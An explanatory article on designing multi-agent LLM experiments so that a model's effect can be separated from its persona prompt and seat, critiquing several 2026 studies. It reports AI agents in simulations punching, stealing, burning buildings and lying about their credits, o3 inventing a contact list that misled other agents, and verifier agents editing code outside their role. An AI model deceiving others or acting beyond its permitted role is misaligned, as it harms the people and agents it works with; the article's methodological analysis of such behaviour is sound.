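# Separating the Model from Its Assigned Role in Experiments with Mixed AI Agents

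## What do "model", "persona" and "seat" mean, and how do they get mixed up?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each train their own. To let a model act as well as answer, researchers wrap it in software that repeatedly gives it a description of its situation, carries out the actions it picks and reports the results. The wrapped model is called an agent. A multi-agent experiment puts several agents into one conversation, game or simulated town. These agents make up the experiment's population, which is single-model if they all use the same model and mixed otherwise.

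Each agent in a mixed population has a model, a persona (the written description of who it is) and a seat (its place in the experiment). Mixed populations seem useful for comparing models because researchers can watch the models bargain, quarrel or cooperate in the same setting, but an agent's persona or seat could produce the behaviour that a table of results lists under the model's name.

### One agent, taken apart

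Suppose a committee of three agents has to divide a budget. The chair speaks first, sees cost figures that the other two members don't, and decides which proposal goes to a vote. What influences the chair's behaviour?

The **model** is the trained language model in a stated version. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, are different models even though they come from the same company.

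The **persona prompt** is the text that tells the agent who it is, what it is like and what it should pursue, such as "You are a patient mediator who wants everyone to leave satisfied." Some are much longer. Those in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) were built from a short biography and up to five sample posts.

The **seat** is the agent's place in the interaction: when it speaks, what it knows, what powers it has and what it stands to gain. The agent in the chair's seat has the cost figures and controls the vote, whatever its persona prompt says.

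Persona prompts and seats are easily confused because people call both "roles". Two experiments from 2026 show the difference. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave agents in a simulated town roles such as scientist, engineer and conflict mediator. These roles were persona prompts, because they appeared in the agents' instructions but did not restrict their actions. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave programming teams a planner, an executor and a verifier. These roles were seats, because the operating system enforced them. The planner could read the full requirements but could not edit code, the executor could edit code but saw only a summary of the requirements, and the verifier judged the result. When Kim and colleagues removed the barriers and relied on prompts alone, the share of tasks passed barely changed. However, the verifiers tried to edit the executor's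 code 256 times, compared with 72 times with the barriers in place, so the prompts alone evidently held them to their role less well.

In what follows, "role" means persona prompt and seat taken together, and only where a study does not distinguish them.

**Settings** get less attention than model, persona and seat. They are everything technical that comes with a model in a run: its temperature (how much chance enters into the choice of each word), whether it reasons at length before answering, the format in which it must call its tools, how much text it can take in at once (its context), and how fast it responds. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the software around it together. In TeamBench, some of the smaller models scored poorly alone and worse in teams. Kim and colleagues trace this mainly to failed tool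 calls and overflowing context, and less to reasoning errors. A reader who saw only the scores might well have concluded that those models were bad at teamwork.

Finally, the surrounding agents can affect how an agent behaves. A chair facing two stubborn members will look firmer than the same chair facing two agreeable ones. Akkil and colleagues found that agents with the same model behaved differently in a mixed town than in a town where every agent shared that model.

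A **run** is one complete execution of the experiment from a fresh start, with empty memories. An **assignment** is the table that lists which model gets which persona prompt and which seat in a run, and most mix-ups among the three start there.

### A gap of 8

Suppose models A and B take the two ordinary members' seats on the committee, the same third model always chairs, and researchers count aggressive acts (threats, insults, broken promises) per 100 turns. There are two persona prompts, a mediator and a strategist. The figures are invented, and for now each is the true rate for its combination, with no random variation.

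| | Mediator | Strategist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Model B | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Average | 3 | 9 | 6 |

Suppose a team always makes A the mediator and B the strategist, so it sees only part of the table. It counts 2 acts for A and 10 for B, a gap of 8, and reports that model B is five times as aggressive as model A.

In the full table, replacing A with B under the same persona prompt adds 2 acts, whichever prompt it is. Replacing the mediator prompt with the strategist prompt adds 6, whichever model receives it. So the model accounts for 2 of the 8 extra acts and the persona for the other 6, but the team credited all 8 to the model. If the team had given A the strategist prompt and B the mediator prompt, it would have counted 8 acts for A and 4 for B, and concluded that A was twice as aggressive.

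Two factors are **confounded** when they always change together, so nobody can tell their effects apart. In the team's study, model and persona are confounded because every observation of B is also an observation of a strategist. The measurements of 2 and 10 are both accurate, but a difference of 8 between the two agents doesn't establish a difference of 8 between the two models.

People make the same mistake when judging each other. In a classic 1977 experiment, Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz randomly assigned participants to invent quiz questions or answer them, and observers judged that the questioner had more general knowledge. The questioner had the better seat, because anyone can ask about what they happen to know. Vul and co-authors later re-examined whether observers ignore the seat or allow for it but misjudge how big an advantage it gives. The second possibility is a bigger problem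 for AI experiments, because a careful reader who knows that the strategist prompt must have had some effect still can't work out from the 2 and the 10 how much to subtract.

Filling in the missing cells fixes this. Two factors are **crossed** when the experiment includes every possible pairing of their levels, according to the glossary that comes with *What are the uses of DOE?*, part of an engineering handbook on the design of experiments (DOE) from NIST, the US standards institute. A level is one of the values a factor can take, such as model A or model B. The table above is crossed because it pairs each of two models with each of two personas. *Back in Style* (2026), on AI systems that imitate customers, uses the same two-by-two design to cross two ways of writing a persona with the model that plays it. A change in how faithfully the simulated customer behaves can then be attributed to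 either the writing or the model.

An experiment separates only the factors it crosses. If the mediator had always been the chair and the strategist always an ordinary member, some or all of the persona effect of 6 might have come from the seat, and nobody could tell from the table. Separating model, persona and seat takes eight cells, with two models, two personas and two seats. It can also make sense to cross only the factor in doubt. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) describes a game between an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen, played with or without a description of each agent's identity and motives. The game and the four labels stay the same, so the text varies but the seat does not.

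Not every study needs to separate model from role, but it helps when authors say whether they have. In *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Shan, Zhang and Liu (2026) distinguish the individual agent, the model behind it and its role (meaning its permissions, roughly a seat), and complain that papers in the field often conflate the three. They concede that each agent in their own experiment keeps one model throughout, so the distinction between role and model is "descriptive rather than exercised". Several published studies of mixed populations have tied each model to one role without acknowledging that this leaves the two unseparated.

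### The equation

The reasoning so far fits into one line:

outcome = average + model + persona + seat + interaction effects + run + noise

The *average* is the mean of the behaviour over all the combinations, which is 6 acts in the example. The *model* term is how far a given model moves the outcome above or below that average. It is −1 for A and +1 for B, which gives the difference of 2 between them. The *persona* term is −3 for the mediator and +3 for the strategist. The *seat* term is zero because both agents sit in the same kind of seat. The average and these terms add up to 6 − 1 − 3 = 2 for A as mediator and 6 + 1 + 3 = 10 for B as strategist, as in the table.

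An **interaction effect** is the part of an outcome that depends on a particular combination, such as one model with one persona. The example has none, so adding the model and persona effects reproduces all four cells. If the last cell were 16 instead of 10, there would be one. The strategist prompt would add 6 acts to model A but 12 to model B, perhaps because something in B's training makes it respond more strongly to that prompt. Model B would exceed A by 2 acts as a mediator and by 8 as a strategist, so the average difference of 5 would not be accurate for either persona.

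How much this matters depends on the size of the interaction. *Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) describes a study in which heavy coffee drinking was associated with about a third of the usual risk of Parkinson's disease in men (relative risk 0.34) and no detectable change in women (1.09). The paper calls a combined figure for men and women meaningless. An average over a mediator and a strategist can be meaningless for the same reason.

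They also point out that an interaction can depend on the scale of measurement. In the original table, with 10 in the last cell, the strategist prompt adds 6 acts for both models, so model and persona don't interact on that scale. Measured as a ratio, the prompt quadruples A's rate (2 to 8) but multiplies B's by only two and a half (4 to 10), so they do interact. Both descriptions are correct, so a paper that reports "no interaction" has to specify the scale. If a prompt made A more aggressive and B less aggressive, however, the interaction would remain on any scale that kept the outcomes in the same order.

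The *run* term covers whatever all the turns in one run share but turns in another run don't. For example, an early insult might sour the committee for the rest of the session. In *Emergence World*, the agents receive live weather and news, so a storm or a breaking story can reach everyone in the town at once. *Noise* covers the remaining variation, since a model given the same input twice may well produce two different outputs.

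This equation is a simplification. It has no separate terms for settings or surrounding agents, but both can still distort the results. If model B always runs at a higher temperature than model A, the model term includes the effect of temperature. If B also always faces a more irritating neighbour, the model term includes that effect too. The equation is mainly useful for getting researchers to ask which term includes each influence.

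### Random assignment, and why repetition is no substitute

Suppose the team can include only two members per run but can run the committee many times. It could flip a coin before each run, giving A the mediator prompt and B the strategist prompt on heads, and swapping them on tails. Over many runs, A has each persona about half the time and averages close to 5, B averages close to 7, and the difference approaches 2, the true effect of the model. The coin flip works because it assigns personas independently of the models, which keeps the persona's effect from being mistaken for the model's. These averages assume that the two agents do not affect each other's aggression, though in a real committee they probably would.

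Researchers have to flip the coin again for each run. If a team flips it once and keeps the result for fifty runs, the personas are in a sense assigned at random, but the study is as confounded as before. Even with a new flip for each run, a small experiment can end up with the same assignment throughout. In four runs, there is a one in eight chance that the coin lands the same way every time. Researchers therefore often use rotation, moving the models through the personas or seats on a fixed schedule so that each model occupies each one equally often.

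More runs alone won't separate the effect of a model from the effect of its role, but they do reduce uncertainty from random error. NIST's glossary defines replication as performing the same treatment combination more than once, which it notes allows an estimate of random error. Suppose single runs vary around their true rate with a standard deviation of 3. With three runs, the team's estimate of the gap between A the mediator and B the strategist has a standard error of about 2.4. With 300 runs, the standard error falls to about 0.24, and the team can be very sure that the gap is close to 8.

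If *m* is the effect of replacing A with B, and *p* is the effect of replacing the mediator persona with the strategist persona, then, ignoring interactions, these runs establish only that *m* + *p* = 8. The model effect could be 8 and the persona effect 0, or they could be 2 and 6. They could also be −4 and 12, in which case B is the gentler model. More runs of the same pairing would only confirm the sum. A single run of A as strategist would be noisy, but it would give some information about the split, which three hundred more runs of the same pairing would not.

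### Three questions a study may be asking

Whether any of this counts against a study depends on what its authors wanted to know.

Researchers may want to know what a model does on average over roles, as when they say "model B is more aggressive than model A". In the original table, B averages 7 and A averages 5. This comparison requires a list of roles that both models play, and the result applies only to that list. In the version of the table with 16 in the last cell, B exceeds A by 5 if the two personas count equally, but by 2.6 if they are weighted for a setting where nine committees in ten want a mediator.

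They may want to know what a model does in one given role. Someone who needs a mediator can ignore the strategist column and compare the two models as mediators, 2 against 4. Roytburg and Ippolito made this sort of comparison in a simulated social network, where the same persona drew 23% fewer comments per post when Magistral-Small wrote for it than when gpt-oss-20b did. Holding the role fixed is enough to answer this question, but a study that tests models only as mediators can't support claims about other roles. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* (Watkins and Newbold, 2020) describes a well-known trial of therapy for depression with the same limitation. The trial compared three versions of a treatment, all of which included a component called behavioural activation, so it could show what another component added to behavioural activation but not what either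 component did without the other.

TeamBench shows why it helps to ask which model is best in a particular role separately from which is best on average. Kim and colleagues tested all 27 ways of assigning three models to the planner, executor and verifier seats. They then computed the pass rate for each company's model in each seat over the nine configurations where it held that seat. Anthropic's model led by about 3 points as executor, OpenAI's had the highest pass rate as verifier, and the margins of error overlapped for planners.

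Or the authors may want to know how a whole deployed combination behaves. A company that is about to release A with the mediator prompt and B with the strategist prompt should expect 2 aggressive acts from the first and 10 from the second, so the difference of 8 is the right number for its purpose. This is the only question that can be answered without separating the factors. Watkins and Newbold make the same point about ordinary clinical trials, which are the best way to find out whether one treatment package works better than another but can't show which component caused the difference. The answer holds only for the combinations tested. If the company later replaces B with A and keeps the strategist prompt, it can't use its old figures to predict the 8 aggressive acts it will see.

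Combinations can still be hard to rank, even when the causes of their performance don't matter. In TeamBench, a team with a Google planner and Anthropic's model in the other two seats passed 26.7% of tasks at about half the cost of an all-Anthropic team, which passed 22.7%. But the detailed ranking of the 27 teams changed so much when the researchers repeated the runs with different random seeds that they based their conclusions on the averages for each seat instead.

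## Which published studies tied each model to one role?

Kim and colleagues could compare models within each role in TeamBench because they ran all 27 ways of assigning three models to three roles. Other studies of mixed populations ran only one assignment of models to roles, which can support some of their conclusions but not others.

### Five towns

*Emergence World* is the most elaborate case. Akkil and colleagues at the company Emergence AI ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days each, with ten agents per town. In four towns, all ten agents used the same model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The agents in the fifth town used a mix of the four models.

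The agents have more than 40 places to visit and over 120 tools. They write blog posts, pay each other in credits and pass laws at a town hall, where a proposal needs 70% of the vote. They need credits to recharge their energy, and they die if their energy reaches zero. Three of the tools let an agent punch someone, steal credits or set fire to a building. The tool descriptions label these acts illegal or criminal, but an agent can gain from some of them. A theft can bring in up to ten credits, and each agent starts with only three. The prompt also lists punching and intimidating among the ways to restore an agent's "influence", just before a warning that physical violence is criminal.

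In the Claude town, all ten agents survived, passed dozens of laws and never punched anyone or stole or burned anything. All ten agents in the Gemini town also survived, but 5.3% of their actions were violations. In the Grok town, 4.6% of actions were violations, and all the agents died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but neglected their own survival, and they all died within a week. Three agents survived in the mixed town.

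Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and published figures from one representative run per town. They report that the broad outcome was the same each time, though the numbers varied.

### Who got which persona

All ten agents have the same tools and starting resources, so their positions are nearly equal apart from their persona prompts. In the mixed town, each prompt was used with only one model. The table lists these assignments, each agent's violations (mostly punches, thefts and arsons) and the share of its actions that were violations.

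| Agent and persona | Model | What the prompt asks for | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora, Resource Strategist | Gemini | Control who gets credits, build loyalty, destabilise rivals | 114 | 7.8% |
| Mira, Behavior Analyst | Gemini | Run social experiments on the others and steer what they do | 102 | 3.1% |
| Anchor, Conflict Mediator | Gemini | Force disagreements into the open | 3 | 0.6% |
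| Blackbox, Intel Specialist | Grok | Gather secrets and use them as leverage | 9 | 1.4% |
| Anvil, Capability Architect | Grok | Test and redesign what agents can do | 1 | 0.2% |
| Genome, Agent Scientist | Grok | Experiment with changing agents' beliefs and habits | 0 | 0.0% |
| Horizon, World Explorer | GPT-5-mini | Go everywhere and try everything | 4 | 2.0% |
| Spark, Innovation Leader | GPT-5-mini | Launch proposals and collaborations | 1 | 0.1% |
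| Kade, Risk Researcher | Claude | Take gambles that others avoid and publish the results | 3 | 0.07% |
| Lovely, Community Anchor | Claude | Organise events, keep the town's history, act as its conscience | 0 | 0.0% |

Some of these prompts are more likely to cause trouble than others. Claude, as Lovely, received what is probably the gentlest of the ten. Lovely is told to be the city's "memory and conscience" and to ask "should we?" when others rush to change things. Gemini received two prompts in which the other residents are something to manipulate. Flora is told to use its resources to "build loyalty or destabilize rivals", and Mira is told to set up trust tests, spread "strategic information" and learn to predict the other residents well enough to engineer outcomes. Gemini also played the Conflict Mediator, which despite its title is told to "manufacture productive conflict", with physical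 confrontations listed among the means.

Flora and Mira committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations, or 91%. The violation rates by model are 4.2% for Gemini, 0.5% for GPT-5-mini, 0.4% for Grok and 0.04% for Claude, which makes Gemini look dangerous. But grouping the same 216 violations by persona makes the Resource Strategist and the Behavior Analyst look dangerous instead. The mixed town's data can't distinguish the effect of the model from the effect of the persona.

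### Does the violation rate follow the model?

Akkil and colleagues write that the violation rates "track underlying model identity, not role assignment", and cite the Risk Researcher, Kade, as evidence. When Claude played Kade in the mixed town, 0.07% of Kade's actions were violations, compared with 3.6% when Grok played Kade in the Grok town.

Kade has the same persona in both cases but different neighbours. Grok's Kade lived among nine other Grok agents, in a town where residents were punching each other within hours. The study's figures suggest that this could matter a lot, because the Grok agents as a group had a rate of 4.6% in their own town and only 0.4% in the mixed one. If Grok's rate as Kade had fallen in the same proportion, it would have been about 0.3% in the mixed town, and the gap between the two models would shrink from about fiftyfold to four- or fivefold. This is a rough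 guess, because nobody has published the run the comparison needs, with Grok as Kade in the mixed town and the other nine agents unchanged.

The Gemini rows also fit the claim poorly. Flora, Mira and Anchor all used Gemini in the same town, yet their rates run from 7.8% down to 0.6%, a factor of 13. Their shared model can't explain that difference, but their personas, luck or a self-sustaining feud might. Anchor's rate is lower than those of Horizon, which used GPT-5-mini, and Blackbox, which used Grok. Without Flora and Mira, Gemini would look much like the other two models.

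Personas alone could produce a result like this. Suppose the strategist and analyst prompts cause violence whichever model receives them. If the researchers had assigned the prompts at random, both would have gone to the same model in 8 of 45 cases, or about 18%. In those cases, one model would appear responsible for nearly all the violence even though the choice of model had no effect.

There is also too little evidence to credit everything to the personas. Anchor's prompt is the only one of the ten that mentions physical confrontation, and Grok acted on it while Gemini hardly did. On the first day of the Grok town, Anchor returned a punch and said "punch the complacency out!", which echoes a line in its prompt calling complacency the enemy. This looks like an interaction effect, with one model taking the prompt more literally than another, but the two Anchors also lived in different towns.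 Anchor's rate in the mixed town is also uncertain. Three violations at 0.6% means it took only about 500 actions, compared with about 3,300 for Mira, so a few more punches would have changed its rate considerably.

### The evidence on the authors' side

The best evidence that the model matters comes from the single-model towns, which together tested four models on the same ten personas. Claude's clean record in its own town can't be due to being assigned gentle prompts by chance, because Claude also played Flora, Mira and Blackbox there. As Flora, it spent part of the first day getting a tax on inactive agents through the town hall, which is the sort of thing the prompt asks for. With the same prompt in the mixed town, Gemini's Flora burned down buildings.

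Kade's record supports the same conclusion. As Kade, Claude committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude town and three in 4,122 actions in the mixed town. All three occurred in one quarrel on day 10, after Flora had burned Kade's home and the library twice. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. The Risk Researcher prompt is a milder test than its name suggests, because it calls for wagers and controversial laws and doesn't mention violence. Still, the violation rate was very low in two very different towns, and it's hard to attribute that to a calming persona.

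However, the single-model towns have their own confound. Replacing Claude with Grok changes all ten agents at once, so each agent's model changes along with those of its nine neighbours. Many violations are responses to other violations, so a model that is only slightly quicker to retaliate might produce a far more violent town. The town's violation rate would then exaggerate the difference between individual agents.

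The results still support a comparison of whole towns. With these ten personas and these rules, ten Claude agents were much more peaceful than ten Gemini or ten Grok agents, and the repeat runs agreed at least in outline. Of the 40 combinations of model and persona, the paper gives rates only for the ten in the Claude town, all zero, and for Grok as Kade. A finer comparison may already be possible because the company has released the logs of the representative runs. Anyone could use them to calculate the remaining rates and check whether, say, Flora has the highest rate under every model with any offenses, though each rate would come from only one run.

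### Mixed town against single-model towns

Akkil and colleagues also compare each model's rate in its own town with its rate in the mixed one. Grok's fell from 4.6% to 0.4% and Gemini's from 5.3% to 4.2%. GPT-5-mini's rose from 0.4% to 0.5% and Claude's from zero to 0.04%. Akkil and colleagues attribute Grok's fall to the restraining influence of calmer neighbours.

That may be right, but the personas changed along with the neighbours. Grok's 4.6% comes from all ten personas, and its 0.4% from only three: the Intel Specialist, the Capability Architect and the Agent Scientist. The logs of the Grok town begin with a chain of punches, threats and theft among Blackbox, Anchor and Flora. In the mixed town, Grok still played Blackbox, but Gemini played Anchor and Flora. A fairer comparison would look at Blackbox, Anvil and Genome in both towns.

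Claude's rise in violations comes entirely from Kade's three acts. At a constant rate of 3 violations in 4,122 actions, a stretch of 1,826 actions would contain none about a quarter of the time, so the absence of violations in the Claude town doesn't show that anything changed. If the quarrel with Flora counts as one event instead of three, that chance rises to nearly two thirds. The episode shows that a Claude agent can retaliate after repeated provocation, but it is weak evidence that Claude agents in general behave worse alongside other models.

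Deception follows the model even less consistently. Akkil and colleagues had a language model flag possible lies, then checked the flags against the town's records, for instance by comparing an agent's plea that it had no credits left with its actual balance. In the mixed town they confirmed 12 deceptions, ten by Gemini agents and none by Claude agents, and they describe this as the same pattern as for violence. But in the single-model towns they confirmed 18 deceptions for Claude, the most of any town, and only 5 for Gemini. If deception were a stable property of the model, Claude shouldn't rank last in the mixed town and first among the single-model towns. Claude's two personas in the mixed town may have been unusually honest, or its neighbours may have affected its behaviour. The difference may also be due to chance, because one plea sent to five neighbours counts as five flags, and all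 the flags in the Claude town came from only about six episodes.

### The caveats and the headline

Akkil and colleagues acknowledge much of this in their limitations section. They make no statistical claims about model rankings because their results come from one representative run per condition, and they offer their observations as illustrations, not causal claims about the models. They note that all five towns had the same ten agents with the same role assignments. They also used fast, cheap models instead of each company's best, so the results may not apply to those.

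These caveats are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The claim that violations track the model and not the role is causal, or close to causal. The paper goes further in defining its crime measure, where it treats a high count under identical rules as "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions".

Angelo's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (2026), an article in *Fortune*, describes five simulations "each governed by a different AI", but it doesn't mention the personas or that each town's figures come from one run. Its headline adds that Grok "committed 180 crimes and went extinct within 4 days". The headline draws on the better-supported half of the study, because it compares towns that had the same ten personas. However, it wrongly attributes the result to Grok itself, when ten Grok agents living together committed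 those crimes and died out. The three Grok agents in the mixed town committed ten violations between them.

The totals also differ between accounts. In their announcement of the study, Akkil and colleagues report 683 crimes for the Gemini town, 183 for the Grok town and 352 for the mixed town, but the counts for the mixed town's agents in the paper's table add up to 237. The table lists 28 arsons for Flora, while an appendix to the same paper lists 56. One of Kade's three violations was a threat, which the table's definition excludes. These discrepancies don't change which agents come out worst, but they are a reason not to rely on exact ratios.

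### One assignment out of 25,200

The mixed town had two places for Claude, two for GPT-5-mini, three for Grok and three for Gemini. The number of ways to distribute these over ten personas is

10! / (2! × 2! × 3! × 3!) = 25,200

and the study used one of them. Nobody would run all 25,200, and rotation makes that unnecessary. Imagine the ten personas in a circle, with the models placed around it as in the published table. Before each new run, the researchers move every model one place along. After ten runs, each model has played every persona, Claude and GPT-5-mini twice each and Grok and Gemini three times each.

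Ten runs of 15 days are expensive, although the towns can run in parallel. But Akkil and colleagues already ran the mixed town several times, and moving the models between those runs would have shown something about the separate effects of model and persona for the same money. Even one extra run would help if it gave Flora and Mira to Claude, and Kade and Lovely to Gemini. The persona reading would gain a good deal of support if most of the violence stayed with Flora and Mira, as would Akkil and colleagues' reading if it moved to Kade and Lovely.

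### Teams with a single score

A fixed assignment of models to roles does less harm when a paper reports only how the whole team did. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of three agents discuss a research topic and write a proposal. They repeated this many times per topic and measured the variety of the proposals with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct ideas among them. When DeepSeek-V3 played every agent, groups with first-year PhD student personas produced more varied proposals than groups of experts from different fields or groups with a leader.

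An appendix tests whether this was specific to using one model. In every session, Agent 1 ran on DeepSeek-V3, Agent 2 on GPT-4o and Agent 3 on Claude Sonnet 4. Three models can fill three positions in six ways, but the study used only this one. The paper lists the "fixed agent-to-model assignment" among its limitations and recommends randomised assignments for future work.

They don't claim that GPT-4o or Claude behaved in any particular way, so their main result still holds. With the expert personas, the mixed trio scored 2.94 against 2.20 for three DeepSeek agents, a gain of 34%. It's less certain that mixing the models produced the gain. The appendix has no all-Claude or all-GPT-4o team, and if either model produces more varied ideas than DeepSeek, three copies of it might have done as well as the trio. Speaking order may matter too, because an early speaker can set the direction for the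 rest. In the groups with a leader, the same model led every time. The gain in those groups was 15%, with a p-value of 0.07, so it could fairly easily be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that mixing models helps groups with experts or a leader but doesn't help student groups. Their own data contradict the claim about student groups. In one experiment, with 5 topics and 25 sessions per topic, the mixed student groups scored 2.64 against a DeepSeek baseline of 2.76. In another, with 20 topics and 50 sessions per topic, these groups scored 3.40 against the same baseline, and 19 of the 20 topics showed a gain. One possible reason for the difference is that a larger set of proposals tends to contain more distinct ideas, so the experiment with 25 sessions would understate the benefit of mixing for every kind of group.

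The same paper contains a properly crossed experiment, but it crosses two personas with two discussion formats and uses DeepSeek-V3 in every position. Changing the format moved the score by 0.46 for senior researchers and by only 0.04 for students.

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rely more heavily on a single assignment of models to roles in *Dr. MAS*, which presents a method for training several agents together by rewarding them when the team succeeds. In one test, three agents answer questions by searching for documents. Each has its own job, or seat: a verifier decides whether the team needs more evidence, a search agent looks for it, and an answer agent writes the reply.

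Feng and colleagues compared two teams. One used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in all three roles. The other used it only as the verifier and gave the other two roles to Llama-3.2-3B, which has 3 billion parameters. The second team performed almost as well, responded 31.6% faster and cost 41.8% less. The researchers take this to suggest that a stronger model in the verifier role is "sufficient to preserve overall decision quality".

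Taken literally, that's a fair description of what they found for this task. Showing that strength matters most in the verifier would also require testing a small verifier with two large helpers, which Feng and colleagues don't report. If that team had also matched the large team, we could conclude that one strong model, or perhaps two, is enough in any role. They also don't report a team of three small Llama models, which would show whether the strong verifier was needed at all. In their other experiments, a team trained with the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen in every role averaged 36.9% on the search questions, against 43.8% for the 7-billion version, so model size probably matters somewhere in the team. But the small Qwen model comes from a different family than the small model in the mixed team.

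Training makes this problem harder to fix than it was in *Emergence World*. Each agent in the mixed team learned only its own role, so by the end the verifier's model was no longer the Qwen that the researchers started with. They couldn't swap the trained models between roles, because a model trained to search has had no practice at verifying. Each new arrangement would need its own training run. With two models and three roles there are eight arrangements, which is manageable but would take a fair amount of compute.

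### When the proposals are already on file

The study by Shan and colleagues shows that a fixed assignment can be nearly harmless when every model does the same job. Three agents running on Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi each read the same security advisory and fill in a form with five fields. They receive an identical prompt, so neither persona nor seat differs between them at this stage, and Shan and colleagues concede that they never make use of the distinction between role and model. However, Kimi ran at a temperature of 0.6 and the other two at 0.1, and the paper acknowledges that model and settings are confounded. The study therefore can't support a claim that Kimi disagrees with the others more often because of its training.

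But Shan and colleagues mainly study how a system then merges the three forms into one and decides whether to act. They saved the forms for 36 cases and applied several merging rules to the same forms. In 12 of those cases, the system should not have acted. With a rule that records every disagreement as a conflict, it acted in none of the 12. With a majority vote, it acted in one, and with a rule that keeps whichever form arrives last, it acted in two to four, depending on the order of arrival.

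This comparison is still valid because every rule merges the same forms, so the models, their settings and their prompts can't explain a difference between the results. The researchers could also try all six orders of arrival with almost no extra work, so they rotated the one position that mattered. That works only because the agents never see each other's answers. In a conversation or a simulated town, changing the order changes what the agents say afterwards, so researchers have to run the whole experiment again.

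The vote and the conflict-recording rule differ on only one of the 12 cases, so the study demonstrates how a vote can hide a disagreement but provides little evidence of how often this happens. The conflict-recording rule also made the system hold back more often when it should have acted. The study can't show that three different models are better than three copies of one, because it didn't include a team of copies. Shan and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that comparison, at matched settings, as future work.

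### Watching without assigning

The AI Village is a long-running project in which agents running on many models share a group chat and use their own computers to pursue open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity or running a merchandise shop. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* counts 19 models and 16 goals over nine months. The project had grown from 4 agents to 27 by the time Kozobarich, who followed it as an outside observer, wrote *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

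The organisers draw conclusions about companies' models from what they see. On its blog, AI Village reports that "Claude agents led on nearly every goal" in 2025. Claude Opus 4 won the shop competition with a profit of $126, against about $40 for its competitors. The same post describes OpenAI's agents as prone to ignoring goals and distracting others. Its main example is o3, which invented a list of 93 contacts, convinced the other agents that it existed and derailed the group for eight hours. AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) also finds that model families behave in distinctive ways.

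Here nobody tied the models to roles on purpose, since the agents mostly share a goal. But each agent carries its own memory file from session to session, and this history can shape its behaviour as an assigned persona would. Kozobarich describes how agents repeatedly summarise their memories until only the conclusions are left, and then trust them. In one poverty project, the agents recorded a charity's polite rejection as proof that their tool was useful, and the claim then grew. An agent that happens to keep spreadsheets in its first week may still be doing so months later because its notes describe that as its usual work. An observer can't tell such a habit from a trait of the model without starting the same model several times with an empty memory.

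AI Digest, which organises the Village, notes in *The AI Village in Numbers*, a comparison of the models' writing styles, that the Village is not a controlled experiment, and Kozobarich calls it "closer to a field site". The individual incidents are still valid as field observations. The o3 episode shows that one agent's invention can come to dominate a mixed group, whatever caused it.

The evidence for the claim about Claude is somewhat stronger than a single incident. Claude's lead recurred across many goals and more than one Claude model, so one agent's odd history is unlikely to explain all of it. The claim is worth testing in an experiment that starts each model fresh several times, with the same goal and the same neighbours.

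## Which designs separate model, persona and seat?

Starting each model with an empty memory removes one source of accidental differences. Researchers still have to choose which model gets which persona and seat in each run, and the list of these assignments is the experiment's design. A well-chosen list can separate the average effects of model, persona and seat in as few as four runs.

Suppose the budget committee now has four members. The models are A, B, C and D, and the persona prompts describe a mediator, a strategist, a sceptic and a newcomer. The seats are numbered 1 to 4 in speaking order, and seat 1 is the chair. Every run uses each model, each persona and each seat once. There are 4! = 24 ways to give the personas to the models. For each of those, there are 24 ways to put the personas in the seats, so the team can choose from 24 × 24 = 576 assignments.

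### Swapping two models

The smallest design takes two runs. In run 1, A is the mediator and B is the strategist. In run 2, A and B swap roles while C and D keep theirs. With the invented rates used earlier (2 and 8 acts for A, 4 and 10 for B), A averages 5 and B averages 7, the same as with the coin flip.

If A and B trade seats as well as prompts, the swap can't show whether the prompt or the seat made the strategist more aggressive. Separating the two effects takes two more runs in which the mediator and strategist personas trade seats. Together, the four runs cover all eight combinations of two models, two personas and two seats.

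Interaction effects are harder to identify. If model and persona don't interact, A and B commit 12 acts in total in each run of the swap (2 + 10, then 8 + 4). An interaction that raised B's count as strategist from 10 to 16 would bring the total for run 1 to 18. But so would an early insult that added 3 acts to each agent's count. Repeating the pair of runs averages out such accidents, but A as mediator still always faces B as strategist, so an effect of that pairing can still be mistaken for an interaction between model and persona.

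### Rotating all four models

A Latin square is a grid in which each letter appears once in every row and once in every column. With runs as rows and roles as columns, the rotation from the Emergence World example produces one: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC.

Huang shows in *Complete Block Designs* why this makes the comparison fair. Model A's average over the four runs is the sum of the overall average, A's own effect, a quarter of each role's effect and a quarter of each run's effect. The role effects are deviations from the overall average, so they add up to zero, and so do the run effects. That leaves only the overall average and A's own effect.

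In Huang's example, four drivers tested four fuel additives in four cars. The drivers' average scores for reducing emissions ranged from 15 to 24, while the additives' averages ranged only from 18 to 22, so the driver mattered more than the additive. If each driver had tested a single additive, the additive tested by the driver who averaged 15 would probably have come last. In the Latin square, each driver tested every additive once, and each additive was used in every car once, so no additive was at a disadvantage because of its drivers.

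Roytburg and Ippolito rotated models across groups of personas in their simulated social network. Their four-model runs used 12 of the 24 possible orderings for each random seed. On the committee, rotating the models separates model from role but not persona from seat, because the persona that starts in the chair stays there.

### The Graeco-Latin square

To move the personas as well, a team needs two Latin squares that fit together. In a Graeco-Latin square, one grid of Latin letters lies on top of another of Greek letters, and every pairing of a Latin letter with a Greek one occurs exactly once. Purdue University's *Latin Squares and Related Designs* (2013) prints one for four additives, four cars, four drivers and four days. With models in place of the Latin letters and personas in place of the Greek ones, it becomes a plan for the committee:

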